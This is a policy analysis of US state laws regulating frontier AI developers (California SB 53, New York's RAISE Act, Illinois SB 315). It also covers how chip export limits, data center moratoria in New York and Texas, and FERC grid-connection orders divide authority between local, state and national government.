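By July 2026, three American states had passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful AI models, and Congress had passed none. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). All three set rules for the models themselves. A model is an unusual thing for a state to regulate because a developer trains it once and then offers the same file everywhere.

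### One model for every state

Car makers can build one car for California and another for the rest of the country. An AI developer would find it much harder to make separate models for different states. Suppose a developer spends $400 million training a model that earns $2 billion a year, 5 percent of it from customers in one state. That state then adopts a rule on training and testing that costs $10 million a year to follow.

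| Developer's choice | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Follow the rule for the one model it offers everywhere | $10 million |
| Stop offering the model in the state | $100 million in lost revenue |
| Train a separate model for the state | $410 million |

The developer follows the state's rule everywhere, which makes it a de facto standard. In this example, any state that provides more than 0.5 percent of the developer's revenue could have the same effect. Illinois would easily exceed that share, but Vermont, with about 0.2 percent of the country's people, probably would not.

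Some features of an AI product are easier to vary by state. A developer can add a filter, an age check or a warning for users who seem to be in a particular state, as websites already sort visitors by location. Adjusting a finished model also costs far less than training a new one. A state rule on how chatbots talk to children might therefore affect only that state's children.

If a state requires developers to test a model or publish a report before release, the effects can't be confined to that state. A developer that tests a model for its ability to help with a cyberattack is testing the same file that people in every other state will use, and anyone can read the report on its website. The developer could release the model in other states first, but it would lose business in the regulating state in the meantime. If it let anyone download the file, copies would reach that state anyway.

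Moving its offices from California to Texas would not help the developer either, since a market-access rule would still apply.

### Who has to comply

GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a page from a legislative tracking service, reproduces the final text of California's law. The law applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. The total includes any further training the developer does on an earlier model. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to reach the threshold.

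Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

The computing threshold works well as a legal trigger because developers can estimate the figure before training begins, and it is the same wherever the computers are. It is a cruder measure of danger, and California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks too. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) counts only a handful of models above the threshold today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold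 of 10^25, a tenth as high, for its stricter duties on general-purpose models.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027, while New York and Illinois ask their own offices to recommend changes to their laws. If only one state changes its threshold, a developer could be above one state's threshold and below another's.

### What the three laws require

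Large developers have most of the duties, and the main civil penalties in all three states apply only to them. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
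| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Same as New York |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
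| Incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Statement every two years | Statement every year |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

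The safety framework is a public document that describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

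Under these laws, a developer chooses its own safety thresholds and precautions, publishes them, and can face a penalty if it does not follow them. None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Large developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, as California's legislature noted, so the main change for them is that a state attorney general can now enforce them.

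The audit in Illinois follows the same approach. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an outside auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, but does not certify that a model is safe. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on its findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with any permitted redactions.

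Lawyers disagree about when some of the Illinois duties begin. The statute sets a 2028 date only for the framework and the audit, so the other duties appear to start when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists incident reports, whistleblower protections and reports on new models under 2028, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts whistleblower protection in 2027.

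### Developers in other states

Mondaq concludes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, and so effectively to every major developer in the world. This will probably be true in practice, but the statutes define their scope in different ways.

SB 53 has no clause on where a developer must be located or offer its model. Its definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who trains a large enough model. Read literally, it would apply to a company with no office, computers or customers in California. Such a company could object that California was controlling conduct unconnected to the state, an objection the Supreme Court left open in the Pork Producers case. The objection would not help a developer with customers in California.

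New York's law is more explicit. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This makes it both a market-access rule and a location rule. A California company that offers a model to New Yorkers has to comply, and so, it seems, does a company that runs its model in a New York data center for customers in Ohio. A developer that closed its New York data center would still have to comply if it kept customers in the state.

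Illinois uses nearly the same phrase, but only for the disclosure statement and fee. Its other duties, like California's, have no territorial limit in the text.

### How New York moved toward California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted SB 53. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a bill that would have gone further than California's law on one central point, by prohibiting developers from releasing a model they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a hundred serious injuries. An earlier draft required outside auditors, but lawmakers had already dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

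The governor signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes for the legislature to pass the following year. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains that the December version applied to "large developers" and offered an alternative to the computing threshold. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, dates the final signature on the negotiated changes to March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced the operative text, removed the ban on release, and adopted California's categories and its definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature's findings also follow California's, in places word for word.

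New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also added the disclosure statement and the fee. According to MultiState, neither was in earlier versions of the bill or in California's law.

Illinois legislators also copied from other states' AI laws. A House bill from February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, borrowed the title of California's law and proposed a public computing center called ILCompute, after California's planned CalCompute. Another bill text from the General Assembly repeats some of SB 53's findings almost word for word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes SB 315, the bill that became law, as substantially modeled on the California and New York laws. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

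### What the later laws add to a developer's costs

SB 53 gives a large developer six main duties. It must:

- publish and follow a safety framework
- publish a report with each new model
- summarize the risks of using its models internally
- report serious incidents
- avoid misleading statements about risk
- protect whistleblowers

New York's law has the first five of these duties and adds two, the disclosure statement and the fee. Illinois has all six and adds four: its own statement and fee, the audit, and the machine-readable summaries. The three laws contain 6, 7 and 10 duties, 23 in all, but they overlap so much that a developer faces only ten kinds of duty. The shorter deadline for incidents does not count as an addition because it is a stricter version of an existing duty. Someone else might count the audit as several duties or leave out the machine-readable format.

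The heater maker's cost model can show how much a developer would gain from a central ceiling. In this hypothetical example, each kind of duty counts as one point of strictness and costs $1 million a year. As in the data-breach example, the first law has a fixed cost of $2 million and each near-copy adds $200,000. The three state laws then cost $12.4 million a year, with $2.4 million in fixed costs and $10 million for the duties. If each state had written its law from scratch, the fixed costs would be $6 million and the total $16 million.

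| Central ceiling that replaces the state laws | Yearly cost | Gain over the present laws | Gain over three unrelated laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's six duties | $8 million | $4.4 million | $8 million |
| All ten duties | $12 million | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Twelve duties | $14 million | −$1.6 million | $2 million |

If the states had written unrelated laws, the developer would welcome a national law even with two extra duties. Under the present laws, it gains very little from uniformity. A national version of SB 53 would save it $4.4 million, but $4 million of that comes from dropping the four duties that New York and Illinois added. That share would probably be larger in reality, because an audit costs far more than filing a form. A developer that asks Congress to replace these three laws is therefore mainly asking for lighter rules, unless it is worried about laws that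 other states might pass.

#### A patchwork or one standard

Lawyers have described the result in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have created a de facto national compliance standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork".

For now, the first description is closer to the truth. One framework, one report for each model and a 72-hour deadline would satisfy most of what the three states require, and none of their requirements conflict. The remaining differences are extra requirements, such as the audit, or separate filings with separate offices. Levi and colleagues are more convincing on the direction of change, since each new law has added something and a fourth state may do the same.

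New York could also add duties without passing another law, because the office that administers the RAISE Act may consider further reporting and publication requirements when it makes regulations. The AI laws could diverge as Australia's companies acts did, perhaps faster, because their subject changes faster and at least one regulator can make its own rules.

### City rules and federal standards

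California's law also centralizes power within the state. It displaces any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further by making regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power. New York's act has no such clause.

These clauses apply the argument for a single regulator to local governments. Making separate versions of a model for Los Angeles and San Francisco is no easier than making them for California and Illinois, and a developer that objects to three state laws would object more to thirty city laws. The legislatures of California and Illinois evidently accepted this reasoning for their own cities, so it is a little harder for them to reject it when Congress applies it to states. They can reply that they wrote their own rules rather than leaving models unregulated.

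By enacting SB 53, California thus moved authority over the catastrophic risks of AI models from local to state government. But this is poor evidence that lower-level rules cause such moves, because the law's findings do not mention any city or county rule. California seems to have acted to prevent a patchwork of rules, as the EU did with the AI Act.

SB 53 also allows for a federal standard on incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Complying with that standard satisfies the state's reporting duty, and failing to comply violates California law.

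The arrangement resembles administrative federalism, except that the state chooses whether to accept the federal standard. California keeps its legal authority and must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies. Federal guidance can qualify, so Congress would not have to pass a law. When the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must align them with federal ones as far as the law's purposes allow.

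New York's version is similar but requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal incident report. Illinois lets a federal standard replace the duties of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits, so a federal rule modeled on California's law would not qualify. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's unsuccessful *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for some harms if they published certain safety documents or committed to following the EU's safety requirements instead.

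These clauses somewhat reduce the demand for federal preemption. If a strict enough federal standard appeared, a developer could avoid some of the duplication without asking Congress to override state rules. They don't help a developer that wants weaker rules, because a weaker federal standard would not qualify.

### Does an indivisible model need a central regulator?

The difficulty of dividing a model can support two opposite conclusions about who should regulate it.

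Model rules are arguably the clearest case for central authority, because a state that regulates the model its own residents use also regulates the model everyone else uses. Justice Kavanaugh's complaint about California's pork law applies more strongly here, since a developer cannot set aside part of a model for one state the way a farmer can set aside some pigs for California.

The problem would be worst if two states contradicted each other. If one required a developer to publish its safety tests on the day of release, and another forbade publication until its officials had reviewed them for a month, the developer would have to delay the release everywhere or stay out of one of the states. A ban on release would also affect people who had no say in it. If New York had kept its original ban, and a developer had complied by withholding a model everywhere, Texans would not have had access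 to it either.

On the other reading, developers' need for one set of practices turns state laws into a single standard, making central authority unnecessary. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market but only about 20 percent of the population. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, endorsed SB 315 and said the three states were beginning to create a de facto national framework. According to Mondaq, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to align with all three laws. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, so the framework shows only how OpenAI planned to comply.

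The second reading fits the laws that exist in early December 2026. They mainly require developers to disclose information, and a Texan loses little when a California law makes a company publish a safety report. In the worked examples, all three laws together cost the developer about 0.6 percent of the model's revenue. Other states therefore bear a small cost and get some useful information.

The first reading would become more persuasive if a state banned the release of certain models or imposed a duty that conflicted with another state's. One such law could be enough, since the developer could not comply by making a separate version. This makes the AI standard more fragile than the one for data-breach notices, where a company can send a different letter to each state's residents. But Congress could resolve a conflict without taking over the whole subject, by letting states copy one approved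 set of rules and forbidding any others, as it did for cars.

#### Requests for a federal law

There is still demand for a federal law despite the states' success, and much of it comes from the states. California's governor presented SB 53 as a blueprint for others while there is no comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it would make a good national standard, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports. When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation.

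They wanted the rest of the country to adopt rules they considered successful. None of them was asking for help with a rule that open borders had weakened. In this they are closer to Crémer and Palfrey's voters, who want to bind other states even when their own state can keep its policy.

Companies were divided over SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic, another large developer, supported it throughout its passage (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*), and an Anthropic representative hoped that other states and the federal government would build on the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the audit would require private firms to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. This objection comes closer to a request for central rules, but it concerns the audit, which is also the most burdensome added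 duty. Lawmakers kept the audit but later amended the bill to clarify who could perform it and to postpone the audit from 2027 to 2028.

### Expertise and secret information

Another argument for central authority, which would hold even if no state had acted, is that states may lack the expertise to test some models. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon may require secret knowledge of weapon design, which a state emergency office is unlikely to have. Fifty states would also have to compete for the few people who can evaluate such models, as national authorities in the EU would have had to. The federal government has intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and staff with security clearances. According to Mondaq, a recent order from the Trump administration created a voluntary program for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to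 determine which models it covers.

Supporters of state regulation reply that the states acted while Congress did not. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois Senate, said her side was "not willing to wait for Congress to act". *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy 2026) reported in June 2026 that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump had warned them not to.

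The reply shows that states were willing to regulate, but not that they could evaluate a dangerous model as well as a federal agency. It is a stronger argument against a federal law that removes state rules without replacing them than against a federal testing program. Some bills in Congress would let only the federal government regulate AI development, and the expertise argument supports them only if a federal body would actually regulate it.

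Enforcing the current state laws also takes less expertise than the argument implies. An official doesn't need to know how to build a weapon to check whether a company published a framework or missed a 72-hour deadline. Judging whether a company followed its framework is harder. Illinois leaves much of that to auditors, and Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, thought specialist firms and large accounting firms could do it. All three laws let developers redact published documents to protect national security and let state officials share incident reports with other authorities.

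A developer may have to report a serious security failure to offices in three states, and each additional office increases the risk that the details will leak. A federal office that received the reports and shared what the states needed would reduce that risk. SB 53 already lets California accept reports made to a federal body in place of reports made to the state.

If Congress gave a federal agency sole authority over secret tests of AI models, regulatory power would move to the federal government for a reason largely unrelated to laws in California, New York or Illinois. State laws might affect the timing, but showing that they caused the transfer would require evidence that members of Congress were responding to them, like the evidence in the 1967 committee reports on cars.

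## Rules on computing power

New York's pause on new data centers, unlike its law on AI models, applies only to buildings in the state, so a developer can build in Ohio and serve New York customers from there. Hayek's argument should therefore apply better to compute rules than to model rules. But different levels of government already control different compute rules, and a power that the national government has always held cannot shift to it from the states.

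| Compute rule | Who holds the power in the United States | Can a developer avoid one state's rule by going elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | The national government | No state has such a rule |
| Land use for data centers | Mostly cities and counties, under state law | Yes, if it has not started building |
| Electricity supply and grid connection | State regulators for retail service, a national regulator for interstate transmission | Yes, but it may have to wait for power there too |
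| Duties on cloud providers to check customers or report large training runs | Unsettled; both levels have proposed such duties | Depends on whether the duty follows the computers or the customer |

### Chips and cloud customers

The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and bars states from taxing exports without Congress's consent. When the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, no state had a chip export rule for it to replace. The department could have adopted the same controls in a country without states, so the controls are not evidence that state rules shift power to national bodies.

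Since then the national government has both loosened and tightened its rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule about Chinese developers who rented restricted chips in data centers outside China. Renting abroad is a way to avoid a rule based on location, in this case a national rule rather than a state or regional one.

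The closest parallel to the claim comes from relations between allies. American limits on chipmaking machines would have achieved less if Dutch and Japanese companies had kept selling theirs, so the US government pressed the Netherlands and Japan to impose limits too. Both adopted their own restrictions in 2023, but neither gave its authority to a common body.

In 2024, California's Senate Bill 1047 would have regulated operators of very large computing clusters, including cloud providers, but the governor vetoed it that September. Before a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it planned to train one. The operator would also have needed a way to shut down the customer's work promptly. SB 53 left out these duties the following year.

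The bill did not limit the duties to clusters in California. The state could probably have enforced them against a large cloud company that did business there, but probably not against an operator in Oregon with no Californian customers.

The federal government had proposed similar duties first. An executive order from President Joe Biden in October 2023 called for reports on large clusters, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The following month, a state senator introduced SB 1047, which borrowed its threshold for a cluster, 10^20 operations a second, from Biden's order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

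### What a site rule costs a developer

Rules on land and power apply where a data center is located, and developers can choose from many locations. They can train a model far from the people who will use it. Even a data center that runs the model for users can usually be in another state.

How strongly a rule pushes a developer away depends on how much the rule costs. A data center that draws 1,000 megawatts all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost $438 million at $50 each. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) estimates that 1,000 megawatts would supply about 750,000 homes. A 10 percent state surcharge on that electricity would add about $44 million a year to the developer's bill.

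Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs roughly $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. He has an interest in quoting large figures, but even if the true cost were $25 billion, the annual surcharge would be less than 0.2 percent of that.

The next table uses Huang's lower figure, an interest rate of 8 percent and New York's state sales tax rate of 4 percent.

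| What the state does | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Adds 10 percent to the price of electricity | $44 million a year |
| Delays the project a year after the developer has spent $2 billion | $160 million in interest |
| Ends a sales tax exemption on $35 billion of chips | $1.4 billion, and more when the developer replaces the chips |
| Delays power for a year to a finished $50 billion site | $4 billion in interest |

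A year's delay at a finished site costs about ninety times as much as a year of the surcharge, not counting lost sales or the aging of the chips. Few developers would install $35 billion of chips without a firm promise of power, so the $160 million case is more typical of a moratorium, and even that equals almost four years of the surcharge.

A state can therefore charge data centers much more for electricity without giving them much reason to leave, as long as it connects them quickly. A pause is far more likely to drive them away. Even then, a developer gains by leaving only if another state can supply power sooner, and many grids have long queues for connection.

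### Local bans and two state pauses

Cities and counties acted first. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, banned data center construction for a year, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Three Indiana counties also suspended projects that year, and DeKalb County, Georgia, delayed new ones through June 2026. By March 2026 lawmakers in at least eleven states had introduced bills for temporary statewide bans.

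Most of those bills failed or stalled. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. It would have stopped data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to Higgins (*In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*).

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state with a data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order stops new data centers of 50 megawatts or more for a year while officials study their environmental effects and write standards. According to Reuters, the state's environmental department will not issue discretionary permits unless it already considers the application complete. Hochul also said she would try to repeal the sales tax exemptions for large data centers. In the worked example, repeal would cost a developer far more than the surcharge.

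Texas followed less than three weeks later, although it had been much friendlier to the industry. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection and to approve no more connections until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the requests. The audit covered water, power, tax incentives, ownership, and effects on neighbors, such as noise.

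Abbott added a second pause on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. On November 3 he lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency resumed issuing permits. One of the first was an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

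The grid pause matters more because most projects have little use for a building permit without a grid connection. As of November 28, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause. ERCOT must file its findings by December 10, and the utility commission plans to discuss them on December 17. Hinojosa takes office in January, so Texas could go almost directly from one pause to another.

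#### Did projects move?

Many people in the industry predicted that projects would leave New York. Digital Realty, which operates data centers, told Reuters that the moratorium would probably push investment to other states. Higgins quotes Sid Jha, who runs a climate risk company, as saying that data centers will "just move to the states with more favorable regulations" until there are clearer federal laws. Jha describes something close to Hayek's mechanism, but he is making a forecast, and neither he nor Digital Realty named a project that had moved.

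By September ERCOT had excluded 373 projects, totaling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study of large users, which could easily give the false impression that developers are leaving Texas. Many requests were speculative before the pause, and the utility commission's chair had said in June that much of the demand would never arrive. Developers can also request power for one project in several places, so if a project drops out of the Texas queue and opens in Ohio, its developer may have planned to build in Ohio all along.

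Local opposition has stopped or changed some projects. Data Center Watch (2026) finds in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that most enacted restrictions were municipal. The group had earlier counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Those totals don't show how many blocked projects reappeared elsewhere.

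In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex land for Project Blue, a large data center that had planned to use city water. The developer redesigned it to need much less water and pursued it on the same land, outside the city limits. Texas developers may have similar options. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that Abbott's order may not apply to projects in about fifty counties outside ERCOT's region, or to those that generate all their own power on site.

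There is good evidence that data center projects can get around local rules, but little evidence so far that state moratoria have led developers to move them to other states. This could change, because the moratoria are only months old and data centers take years to plan and build.

#### From city hall to the statehouse

Some states have taken power over data centers from their cities and counties. According to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*, at least nine states considered twelve bills in two years to curb local control of data centers and AI. Several copied model legislation from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. To compete with nearby states such as Virginia, West Virginia passed a law overriding local rules.

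Here power shifted upward within a state, with help from an industry seeking relief from local rules. But West Virginia centralized power to regulate less and compete with its neighbors, which is not the route Hayek described.

Legislators in other states may hesitate to copy West Virginia. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) says that states overrode local limits on housing but are unlikely to do the same for something as unpopular as data centers. The pauses in New York and Texas support that view, since both governors used state power to restrict building.

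### The request to FERC

The main federal move concerns connections to the electricity grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, while state commissions regulate sales to the final customer. Until recently, FERC had left the connection of loads (customers' demand for electricity) to the states and their utilities.

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to begin a rulemaking on how large electricity loads connect to the grid. In his letter, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), Wright acknowledged that FERC had not historically exerted jurisdiction over these connections. He argued that it could do so where a large load connects directly to the interstate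 transmission system. He attached a draft proposal and asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

The department also argued that large connections affect wholesale rates, which FERC already regulates. It said states would keep their power over retail sales and where data centers are built, according to National Law Review (2025).

State regulators still had objections. PJM runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and Washington, DC. OPSI (2025), which represents the state commissions in that region, replied that nearly all loads connect through a retail utility or similar company over which FERC has no authority. According to the *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners*, nineteen state commissions had filed comments, and all were concerned that FERC might intrude on state authority over retail service.

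Parts of the data center industry were wary of a national rule. Meta warned FERC against a "one-size-fits-all" solution and preferred guidance, with minimum standards where appropriate. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, asked for a measured approach and called states "indispensable partners". NARUC selected these passages to support its own position, so they probably understate the industry's interest in federal help. Even so, they fall well short of the car makers' request for a single national standard in 1967. Companies that already had good arrangements with local utilities could lose time if FERC replaced those arrangements.

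#### What FERC decided

FERC first acted on a narrower subject in December 2025, when it ordered PJM to write rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. It also affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over retail rates and the siting of power plants, according to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In June 2026 it largely upheld the order and accepted parts of PJM's new rules.

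On June 18, 2026, FERC responded to Wright's request by ordering the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain within 60 days why their existing rules were adequate for large loads, or to propose changes. It did not adopt the national rule he had proposed. The orders covered how operators study requests, how they keep other customers from paying for a data center's equipment, and how they could connect a data center sooner if it agreed to use less power when the grid was strained.

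The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes the limits of this approach. Each operator may propose its own definition of a large load, though FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts. The orders don't apply to most of the Southeast and Northwest or to much of the desert Southwest, even though developers have planned many data centers in Georgia, Utah and Arizona. They also don't apply to ERCOT, which is outside FERC's jurisdiction. States still decide how utilities recover transmission costs from retail customers.

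Energy analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) thought the orders would also protect FERC from lawsuits over its authority for now. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators failed to find them, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

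However, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have limited state authority. PJM wanted to cut power to large loads that had no matching new generation. In October, FERC found that this part of the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators then filed further reforms. PJM's proposal would combine requests from large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

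As of early December 2026, a national system for connecting large loads has been formally proposed but not enacted. The PJM rules for data centers beside power plants have been partly enacted. These rules shift little regulatory authority, if any, to the national level, because FERC based them on its existing authority over transmission and confirmed the states' authority over retail service.

### Why the federal government acted

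The order of events counts against state moratoria as the cause.

| Date | Action | Level |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden orders agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers | National |
| July 2025 | Trump issues an AI plan and an order to speed federal permits for data centers | National |
| August 2025 | St. Charles bans data centers for a year | Local |
| October 2025 | Wright asks FERC to act on large loads | National |
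| June 2026 | FERC issues orders to six grid operators | National |
| July 2026 | New York pauses large data centers | State |
| August 2026 | Texas pauses grid connections | State |

Both state pauses came after FERC's June orders, and the Texas pause concerns a grid that those orders could not apply to. Some local bans came before Wright's letter, but he didn't mention them. He wrote about reviving manufacturing and advancing American AI, both of which would need extraordinary amounts of electricity. FERC gave similar reasons in June, including American leadership in "the global race on artificial intelligence". Trump's 2025 plan was subtitled *Winning the Race*, and China was the main rival.

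Electricity demand would have required some federal response even if every state had welcomed data centers. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and that their share could double or triple by 2028. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) described urgent challenges in serving the influx of large electricity users while keeping electricity reliable and affordable.

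A better argument for the claim is that utilities had different connection procedures, under different state regulators, and Wright's draft would have standardized them. Differing state and utility practices were thus part of the problem he wanted to solve. But he asked for speed and gave no example of a state rule that had stopped a project. Demand for power and competition with China explain the federal move much better than state regulation does.

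Spillovers may also create demand for federal rules. PJM operates a single wholesale market, so a data center in Virginia can raise the cost of power in New Jersey, and New Jersey cannot prevent this by banning data centers at home. It is uncertain how much this has raised bills. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found little evidence that data centers were affecting electricity rates nationwide, according to East Idaho News' *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s Congress under siege* (2026).

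#### Federal land

The federal government can also avoid local land use rules by offering its own land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. City and county zoning has much less force on federal land. A data center there still needs electricity, though, which it may have to buy from a state-regulated utility.

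This policy transfers no authority, because the national government already controlled the sites and every county keeps its zoning power elsewhere. But it weakens local governments' bargaining position, since a developer they refuse can seek to build on one of the national sites instead.

#### Bills in Congress

Congress has shown little interest in overriding local decisions. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data center growth, which they said would protect workers, consumers and the environment. Senator John Fetterman replied that a moratorium was "China First", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

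In August, Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican in a close race, proposed the reverse of preemption. His bill would bar federal agencies from overriding local decisions on data centers or using federal money to make states and localities give up their authority, according to WKAR's *Barrett legislation would bar federal override of local data center decisions* (2026).

A more modest bill drew wider support, passing the House overwhelmingly by mid-September, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). It would require state regulators to consider making data centers bear the cost of their electricity. In 1982, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to impose a similar duty to consider federal electricity standards. State regulators could still reject the idea, so the bill would add a federal procedure but leave the decision with the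 states.

### Ireland, the Netherlands and the EU

European countries restricted data centers earlier than American states did. Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. After the national energy regulator tightened its connection policy in 2021, the grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that allows new connections but requires large data centers to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. Ireland kept its restrictions for years without a supporting EU rule, even though developers could build in another member state and still serve Irish customers. The threat of losing data centers was less effective because Ireland's grid could not supply them anyway.

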